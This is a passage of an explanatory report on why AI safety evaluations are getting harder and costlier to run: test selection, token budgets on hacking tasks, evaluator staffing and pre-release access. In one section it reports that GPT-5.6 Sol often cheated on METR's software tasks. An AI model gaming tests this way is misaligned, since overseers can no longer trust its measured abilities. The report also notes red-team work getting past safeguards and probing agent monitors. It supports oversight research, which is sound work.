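The load quadruples each time if every change gets every test. If the developer tests a fixed number of batches instead, it only doubles.

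Google had a similar problem. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao et al., 2017) describes a central system that carried out 150 million test runs on an average day, while Google's programmers submitted about one change per second. Google had tried to test each change separately, but the rate of changes and the number of tests were both growing roughly linearly, so the computing required grew quadratically, which Google could not sustain even with its resources.

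It first turned to batching. At busy times the system collected changes for about 45 minutes and then ran the relevant tests once on the combined result. This saved a lot of computing, but programmers waited longer for feedback, up to nine hours in bad cases. Batching also made faults harder to trace, because any change in the batch might be responsible. If one of 1,000 changes has broken a test, finding it by repeatedly halving the list takes about ten more runs. Anthropic had similar trouble tracing the complaints about Claude Code, although only three changes caused them.

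The second remedy was to run only selected tests. Memon and colleagues studied a month of records from early 2016, in which code changes affected 5.5 million tests. Only about 63,000 of these ever failed. Failures also clustered close to the changed code. On Google's map of which pieces of code depend on which others, tests more than ten steps from a change almost never detected a fault. In a simulation on past records, skipping those tests cut computing by 42% without missing any faults. They warned that the ten-step cutoff might not suit other companies.

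Growth soon uses up a one-off saving like this. If changes and tests both doubled every year, the load would be back at its old level in less than five months. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's demand for testing would still grow by a double-digit percentage each year if left unchecked. Google's newer method uses machine learning to choose the tests most likely to fail, as Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues had done at Facebook in *Predictive Test Selection* (2018). At Google, running a quarter of the tests catches 85% of breakages, and the median time to detect a new one fell from 107 minutes to 37. Google still runs the full set every hour or two, so it can find the other 15% later. Selection is riskier without these full runs. *What helped, and what did not?* (2021) compares several techniques for skipping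 tests and finds a clear trade-off between how much testing they save and how many failures they miss.

### AI-written code and its reviewers

AI has since sped up coding, and the best evidence on whether checking has kept up comes from one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues normally review) from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate AI's effect, the study compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. The estimated gain was about 1.5 times. Output per active developer roughly doubled, from 21 pull requests a month to 44, but some of that rise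 may have had other causes.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total had grown so much, the number of pull requests with some human review still more than doubled. Like the evaluators in the earlier invented example, people checked more work but a smaller share of the total.

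He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, although this measure misses security holes and faults that surface late. Testing also showed no clear sign of falling behind the way review did. Maintenance work, which includes writing tests, grew about as fast as overall output. The firm was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other firms may have seen a smaller surge.

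Other studies disagree about whether AI-assisted programming causes maintenance problems. Among those that He and colleagues review, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that it concentrated maintenance on a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. Borg and colleagues (2026) found in a controlled experiment that there was no penalty when other developers later took over code written with AI help. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that AI-written code has outpaced human review at one firm, but the evidence that this has done damage is still weak.

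### Where the comparison fails

Software tests usually have a definite right answer, such as the correct sum of two numbers, but their results can still mislead. Google found that 84% of its tests' changes from pass to fail came from "flaky" tests, which can give different results on the same code. Engineers can treat that variation as noise, but in an AI system it is often part of the behaviour being tested. A safeguard that fails once in 100 attempts has a real weakness. It can also be unclear what counts as a pass. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

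Software tests are also cheap to repeat. Google could afford 150 million test runs a day, whereas the median attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168 and took more than 15 hours. Google reached a point where it couldn't test every change, and AI evaluators will reach that point at a far smaller scale.

Google's method of selecting tests may not work well for AI models either, because nobody knows which behaviours depend on which parts of a model. As a substitute, Sheng and Lu tested whether signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer, or the difference between the old and new models' predictions, could show which answers an update would break. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, and differences between versions helped more often with programming, but no signal was best across all tasks and updates. The signals also require access to a model's internal workings,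 which outside evaluators often lack.

A more practical approach is to run a small set of tests after every change and save full evaluations for major ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tests, drawn from important tasks and past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, its instructions or its reference documents change. *RADE* recommends adding fresh cases each time. Using a small set would keep the cost of most retests low, but a set built from past failures is worst at catching new kinds of failure. It would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because OpenAI had not thought to test for that before a release.

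## The computing cost of an evaluation

A small set of regression tests is cheap enough to run after every change. A full evaluation of a major new model costs much more, because it now includes tests in which an agent works for hours. The computing cost depends on the number of attempts, the number of tokens the model uses in each one and the price per token.

### Why agent tests cost more than question lists

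In a question-and-answer test, the model reads a question and writes an answer, usually within a few thousand tokens. An agent works in steps. At each step it uses a tool such as a command line or a web browser, receives the output and decides what to do next. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the software around it sends the whole record of the attempt every time, and the model has to reread it.

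Because the model rereads the whole record at each step, the total number of tokens it reads grows much faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 55,000 tokens over 10 steps (1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000) and about 5 million over 100 steps, so ten times as many steps take roughly 90 times as many tokens. Developers usually charge less for text that a model has already read, and evaluators can have the model replace old parts of the record with a summary, but long attempts are still expensive.

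Some of the most detailed public data on evaluation costs comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many agents through the same tests. HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, covering nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is $1.84 per attempt and about $500 for each model on each benchmark. By April 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 26,597 attempts.

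Costs varied widely around those averages. One run through GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and the software directing it. The range is partly due to token prices, since Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Spending more did not reliably give better results. On a set of 300 web tasks, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

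Tests of research skill can cost even more. PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per run, including the grading. MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics chip for each of 75 data-science competitions, and one run costs about $5,500. These tests matter for safety because evaluators want to know how much AI research a model can do by itself.

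HAL's $40,000 paid for only one run of each agent on each benchmark, which is too few to measure reliability well. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed in eight runs out of eight. Such an agent must be dependable on some tasks and poor on others, because if every task had the same 60% chance of success, it would pass fewer than 2% of them eight times in a row. Running HAL's whole set of evaluations eight times would cost about $320,000. HAL has paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

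### Token budgets and measured ability

Evaluators usually limit the computation an evaluation uses by setting a token budget for each attempt. If the model hasn't finished when the budget runs out, the attempt counts as a failure. For a long time the size of the budget made little difference, because models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. That changed with the models of November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. On hacking tasks, AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

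In June 2026 the institute published a broader study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which used 12 models and seven benchmarks. The main experiment tested six models, three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, on the same five benchmarks, which covered software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at each task, for a total of nearly 24,000 attempts, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct (or its score, on the medical test), while in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

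The benefit of going beyond the usual budget depended heavily on the test.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
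| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

*Figures from McFadyen and colleagues. Gains are in percentage points, except on HealthBench, which has its own scale.*

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 tasks. The usual budgets for the software tests were already large, so the small gains there don't mean that a small budget is enough. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software scores by about 25%.

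For the other two benchmarks, both on hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier results from an overlapping set of models. On a set of 71 short tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On the cyber range The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, so even these budgets were too small to show the models' full capabilities.

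AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. Feedback from the evaluator can serve the same purpose. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points to the score when the evaluator told models whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. Such feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, where an attacker can often see whether an attack worked, but less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

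A model's score also depends on how the evaluator divides the token budget. Splitting the tokens for one long attempt among ten shorter ones, and counting a success if any of them succeeded, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it raised the average by only 3 points, and three of the newest models did worse. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that three sessions did better than either one long session or ten short ones on a shape-packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens. An evaluator looking for a model's upper limit may have to try several ways of dividing the budget, which uses more compute.

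McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple software to direct every model, and they regard their results as a lower bound on what larger budgets can achieve. Tailoring the software to the task might produce better results with the same number of tokens.

### How a cheap test can understate danger

A small token budget lowers scores most on the longest tasks. These generally need more tokens, so attempts at them are the first to be cut off, while short tasks still get a full attempt. In hacking, the longest tasks include complete attacks on a network, which worry evaluators most.

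AISI measures models' hacking ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the most capable models in its July post, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A government that had decided to act once models could do eight hours of hacking work would have waited if it had relied on the smaller test, even though the larger one showed models well past that threshold. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens.

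The success rate on a given set of tasks can also change a lot with the number of tokens the model can use. AISI's March post gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. An attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 40% chance of at least one success at the lower rate and 97% at the higher one.

Small token budgets also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released in the year before the July post, AISI found that the growth trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who kept the same small budget for years to compare models fairly would underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

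### How fast the cost is growing

To estimate the growth in cost, we need to know how many more tokens a longer task takes. AISI found that the number rises with the time a skilled person would need, following a power law:

*tokens needed = constant × (human time)^a*

If the exponent *a* is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If *a* is 0.7, the longer task needs about 1.6 times as many. AISI's estimates range from roughly 0.7 to 1.0, based on the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks.

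The number of tokens needed also depends on how quickly the hardest tasks within models' reach are getting longer. AISI had previously estimated that time horizons in hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/4.7), or 5.9, in a year. The number of tokens needed for these tasks then grows by a factor of 3.5 (5.9^0.7) to 5.9 a year.

But AISI's own examples imply faster growth. According to the July post, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. From a minute to an hour, the time rises 60-fold and the tokens about 1,000-fold, which gives an exponent of about 1.7. From a minute to a week, the exponent is about 1.8 for a 40-hour working week, or 1.5 for a full week of 168 hours.

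Rounding could explain part of the difference. With an exponent of 1, if a task that takes a working week uses a billion tokens, an hour-long task uses 25 million and a minute-long task about 400,000, though few people would describe 400,000 as "thousands". With an exponent of 0.7, the minute-long task would use more than 4 million tokens, which contradicts the example. AISI says the work behind the power law is forthcoming, so the discrepancy is unresolved.

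The next table shows how much the answer affects the cost. It starts from $168, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range in November 2026. It assumes that token prices stay the same and that evaluators keep lengthening their tests as models improve.

| Exponent | Growth in tokens per year | Cost of one attempt, late 2027 | Cost of one attempt, late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.5 times | $580 | $2,000 |
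| 1.0 | 5.9 times | $990 | $5,800 |
| 1.5 | 14 times | $2,400 | $34,000 |
| 1.8 | 24 times | $4,100 | $98,000 |

*Illustrative calculation, rounded.*

The fitted exponents deserve more weight than the examples, because the examples are round numbers meant to give a sense of scale. The Last Ones also fits the exponents fairly well. If a one-hour task takes 1.5 million tokens and the exponent is 1, a 20-hour task takes 30 million, the smallest budget with which any model finished The Last Ones. The fit may be too low, though, because it can't include long tasks that no model solved within the tokens evaluators allowed. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, which asks models to rebuild existing programs, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

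The horizon's growth rate may also be underestimated, because AISI measured the 4.7-month doubling time with only 2.5 million tokens per task. If the true trend were 60% steeper, horizons would grow 17-fold a year, and the tokens needed would grow 7- to 17-fold even with AISI's fitted exponents. So it seems safer to treat growth of 3.5- to 5.9-fold a year as the low end of the plausible range.

The time a task would take a person does not predict its computing cost very well. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest correlation between experts' estimates of how long programming tasks would take and the number of tokens that agents used. Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour. An evaluator who sets each task's token budget from human time alone will therefore cut off some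 attempts that needed more tokens.

### Why falling prices help evaluators less than attackers

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of graduate-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

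If evaluators' costs fell like that, the savings would easily outweigh the growth in tokens. But much of the fall comes from users switching to newer, cheaper models that match an older one's score, and an evaluator who has to test GPT-6.2 Astra can't test a cheaper model instead.

Evaluators' costs depend on the price of running the newest models, which has been rising. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the price of running frontier models through benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. That range includes the 3.5 to 5.9 calculated from AISI's figures, although the tests and method were different.

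AISI's costs show no sign of falling either. In its March tests, every run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost less than $60, so a run that reached the limit cost less than $1.20 per million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in November cost about $2.30 per million. The two figures come from different models and tasks, so they don't establish a trend.

Attackers benefit fully from falling prices because they can use whichever model is cheapest. If the 13-fold annual fall applied to hacking, an attack that cost $168 in November 2026 would cost about $13 a year later. Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall fastest just after models first reach a given level, at a rate equivalent to a 75-fold fall per year. An ability that appears only at a very large budget may therefore become affordable to many more people within months, and an evaluator who didn't test for it because of the cost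 would have given no warning.

### Chips or budgets?

The world's capacity to run agents is also growing fast. Li found that it had grown much faster than raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6 times (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI, November 2026). Chips can improve at running models by much more than their raw speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

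Growth of 4.6 times is close to the middle of the range from 3.5 to 5.9, so evaluators with a constant share of the world's computing capacity could just about keep up with the growing length of attempts if the number of models and retests stayed the same. They could not keep up if the steeper law is right.

Safety testing uses so little of the world's AI computing capacity that it could grow a great deal without running short of chips, if evaluators can pay for them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra used roughly 0.9 billion tokens in total, which those providers process in less than a fifth of a second. A thousand evaluations of that size would use as many tokens as they process in about three minutes.

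A general shortage of computing power could still make evaluations more expensive. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold. If that continues, it expects the price of using the best models to rise, and an evaluator with a fixed budget could then afford fewer attempts. Developers could prevent this by giving evaluators free access, although they could also limit how quickly evaluators may use the models.

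The cost of testing is currently small for a frontier developer but serious for a university group. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. Running HAL's benchmarks eight times would cost about $36,000 per model, less than 0.1% of that. But a single GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget, and comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost over $150,000.

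AISI's figures suggest that government safety institutes can afford to test frontier models, at least on short hacking tasks, although the article lists them among the organisations that run out of money before they run out of technical options. AISI reported an average of about $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of its 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model, or $53,000 a year for 15 frontier models. A national institute can afford that, and probably will be able to for a year or two at the lower growth rates. Universities and small nonprofits are likely to drop out first, which would leave fewer organisations doing independent testing and give outsiders less chance to check what developers report.

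Spending more money also can't fully solve the problem of time, because an evaluator can run many attempts in parallel but must still wait for each one to finish. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours. If attempts grew 3.5 to 5.9 times longer each year and models worked at the same speed, one attempt would take between one and three weeks by late 2028.

### Ways to spend less

Evaluators have already made question-based tests far cheaper to run. HELM, a large collection of such tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost up to $10,926 in fees for a single model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes later work that cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another project, tinyBenchmarks, replaced a test of 14,000 questions with 100 chosen ones and had an error of about 2%. This works because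 many questions provide much the same information about which model is better.

For agent tests, the best comparable saving is only 2- to 3.5-fold, and it comes from keeping just the tasks that earlier agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time. Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to remove (TerminalBench had 86 in the AISI study), and each remaining task needs a long attempt with an unpredictable result. No general method of saving exists for tests in which the agent has to train a model. If the tokens needed for agent tests grew by a factor of 3.5 to 5.9 a year, that growth would cancel even a 3.5-fold saving in 8 to 12 months.

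These methods also suit leaderboards better than safety tests because they preserve the ranking of models, while a safety evaluator needs to know whether a model can do a specific dangerous task. Dropping the tasks that earlier models always failed would remove the ones where a first success matters most. If evaluators had applied this method using only GPT-5.6 Sol's results, they would have dropped the Zero Energy task, which both Astra models solved.

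Another approach is to keep all the tasks but stop repeating them once the result is clear. AISI's free tool optstop does this. After each batch of results, it calculates a credible interval, the range in which the model's true performance probably lies. It stops when that range is narrow enough or no longer changing; otherwise, the evaluation runs to its planned end. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch tested the tool on an evaluation with 200 items, each run 10 times. In nine settings, it removed between 57% and 97% of the 2,000 planned trials, with conclusions equivalent to those of the full run.

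Savings that large are unlikely on the most expensive safety tests. They came from tests on public benchmarks such as MATH, which contains competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. A 97% saving leaves about 60 trials for 200 items, so most items never ran. That is enough to estimate an average score, but not to find out whether the model can do each task. AISI's *Optimal stopping* also notes that the savings may be smaller when the evaluator has planned fewer trials. Zero Energy had one task and 12 attempts, which leaves little to cut, although stopping even a few attempts early would save hundreds of dollars.

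Early stopping also loses its saving when successes are rare, because the tool sensibly requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. An evaluator needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an ability that works 1% of the time. At $168 each, those attempts would cost about $50,000.

Irregular suggests choosing the token budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Evaluators can avoid much of the waste by choosing the budget where cost per success is lowest. However, that budget matches an attacker who wants to limit spending. A government determined to break into a particular network might spend far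 more per success, so a test of the worst case needs a larger budget.

Predicting the result of a long attempt from a short one would save the most computing, and AISI is working on a way to do this. In its March tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the average success rate, so an evaluator could in principle test at small budgets and extrapolate to larger ones. Extrapolating is harder for a single long task, because the success rate may stay at zero until the budget is large enough to finish it. On The Last Ones, an evaluator can at least count how many of the 32 steps a model completed before it ran out of tokens. Zero Energy has a single goal, so a failed short attempt is much weaker evidence of whether a longer one would have worked.

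## Evaluators' staff, time and access

An evaluator with enough money can buy more computing power almost at once, but hiring specialists takes months. Only the developer can give outsiders more time with a model it hasn't released. Evaluators publish their headcounts, their budgets and the number of models they have tested. These figures roughly indicate how fast capacity is growing but are a poor guide to how thorough the tests were.

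### How many evaluators there are

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a technical team of over 30 in May 2024. By spring 2026 it had over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT, its parent department. These rounded figures work out to growth of 80% to 90% a year. If Kumar and Manning's forecast of about 15 new models near the frontier each year is right, that number hardly grew over the same period, so AISI has more people per frontier model than it did in 2024, although each model now takes more work to test.

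It is less clear that the AI Security Institute is still growing. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its whole workforce, including non-technical staff, at roughly 100. Recruiting is hard because nobody below the senior leaders can earn more than £145,000 a year, while AI companies offer some of the same people millions. The institute receives £66 million a year. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22% of that, so the pay ceiling probably limits hiring more than the budget does. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the pay ceiling stays, that money will be easier to spend on computing and buildings than on experienced staff.

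The New York Times put the 2026 funding of CAISI, the American institute, at about $10 million, roughly a ninth of AISI's. Even so, CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, NIST. That day it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Together with updated versions of the agreements Anthropic and OpenAI first made in 2024, these brought the number of developers with agreements to five, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported.

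METR, a nonprofit, lists 25 technical staff and seven in operations, besides its leaders and policy staff. It seems to find hiring easier than AISI does. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions recruits from top doctoral programmes and strong interest from candidates. Money is not its main problem either. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, though some of that may be for later years.

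Developers and their partners can assemble far larger teams. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that over 70 experts from Microsoft's red team, which simulates attacks, spent several weeks testing GPT-5 before its release. That is nearly three times METR's listed technical staff, working on one model. But Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its testing was not independent.

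Adding up the staff of all these bodies would overstate growth, because they recruit from one another, and such moves don't increase the total number of specialists. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office's safety unit took early members from Oxford, Google and AISI.

A new institute may not add much capacity either. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In an exercise on agents, Kenya's institute built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator needs control over its methods and findings, the means to run and repeat tests,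 and continuity. Perhaps few of the newer institutes have all three.

### What the totals leave out

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, so it averaged about 16 a year, close to the number of new frontier models. The total counts quick checks and deep tests alike, so it does not show that every frontier model was tested thoroughly. AISI's staff also do a great deal of other work, including a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, published in 2025. Dividing staff by models would therefore exaggerate the labour that went into each test.

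CAISI's total of 40 is not comparable, because it counts evaluations rather than models and includes work done after release. CAISI and AISI published a joint test of an unreleased Claude model in November 2024. If all 40 of CAISI's evaluations came after that, it completed about 27 a year. At that rate, a budget of $10 million would allow about $370,000 per evaluation if CAISI did nothing else. Some of the evaluated models remain unreleased, so outsiders have little chance of judging how thorough those evaluations were.

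The number of reports METR publishes can be a misleading measure of its work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three model evaluation reports from 2024, nine from 2025 and only two from 2026. The number fell while funding rose, because METR turned to larger projects. It studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Its staff also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, and later three weeks on OpenAI's systems, looking for ways around the software that monitors the companies' own agents.

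METR considers regularly assessing a whole company much more promising for detecting misalignment than testing one model at its release. That may well be right, especially since developers use powerful models internally first. But because of this preference, more money for METR will not necessarily increase the number of models it tests.

### The stages of an evaluation

METR (2026) published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI gave it access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its agent software and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

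METR then ran the model on a set of software tasks. This stage is mostly automated, but the results needed a lot of interpretation because the model often cheated. METR estimated the length of task the model could complete half the time at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Someone who knows the tasks well has to decide which attempts were legitimate. METR did not regard any of its estimates as robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

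OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's text. METR understood that the review was for confidential information, and it made no changes to its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The table sets out what each stage mainly requires.

| Stage | Scarce experts | Waiting time | Developer's help |
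|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on terms | Legal and security staff | Days or longer | Essential |
| Connecting the tests to the model | Engineers | Short, unless something breaks | Access and setup instructions |
| Running the tests | Few | Hours or days per attempt | A high enough usage limit |
| Checking the attempts | Specialists in the tasks | Short | The model's raw reasoning |
| Judging the risk | Senior researchers | Depends on the developer's answers | Internal results and incident reports |
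| Review before publication | Few | Depends on the developer | Legal and communications staff |

*The author's classification, based mainly on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.*

More staff would speed up the checking but would do little to shorten the stages in which evaluators wait. When evaluators test safeguards, they also wait for the company to respond. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, The New York Times reported. After the red team finds a weakness, the company tries to fix it and reports back, and each fix needs another test.

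The developer's own staff can also become a bottleneck. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared unpublished evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, which examined one of the company's risk reports. If eight evaluators each asked 25 questions before a launch, the developer would have 200 to answer at its busiest time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest that developers appoint a liaison for evaluators and that both sides use standard terms, so that they spend less time negotiating.

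### Days before a launch

In July 2026 several evaluators described their working conditions in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some said they now had far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, saying "you have to stay on their good side."

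When evaluators share a limit on tokens per minute, that limit can matter as much as the number of days they have access. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on AISI's Zero Energy range used roughly 0.9 billion tokens. On a hypothetical connection that allows 400,000 tokens a minute, one evaluator could process 0.9 billion tokens in about a day and a half. If four evaluators shared the connection equally, each would need about six days to process the same number.

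Developers' documents give some idea of how long evaluators get. The figures below come from miclchen's compilation, which draws mostly on system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models) and METR's reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the research, and a person spot-checked it.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
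| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

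*The two figures for o3 and o4-mini are OpenAI's and METR's. SecureBio tests for biological risks.*

These windows have not shrunk steadily. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. The clearest decline is in AISI's time with Claude models, which fell from about a week to three working days. The complaints to Axios may reflect a recent change that the table doesn't capture, since the table ends in April 2026 and includes only tests with a published length.

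The evidence that the windows are too short is stronger. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most testing methods and serious risks. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 had a window that long. METR received it on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release, and actively worked on it for three of those four weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* also found that access to unreleased models rarely began more than a few weeks before launch.

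An evaluator with too little time may have to drop the most important tests. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ahead of the launch on 5 February. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Extra staff could have given only limited help, because evaluators have to design an experiment, run it and see what goes wrong before they can improve it.

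Anthropic has partly acknowledged the problem, describing the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as having come at "fairly short notice", with a "very rapid turnaround". Charnock and colleagues point out that developers have reasons to limit testing, since a longer test takes up more of their employees' time and may delay a release, while deeper access increases the risk that someone will leak or steal valuable information. They think developers can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and records of who has opened which files.

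### Access by permission and by law

Voluntary access can be extensive. CAISI often receives models with reduced safeguards or none. In September 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had tested its systems at several stages of development and seen internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). A year later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model.

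The decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's. Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. An official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On 12 October Britain announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. But Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, would not promise that the arrangement would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

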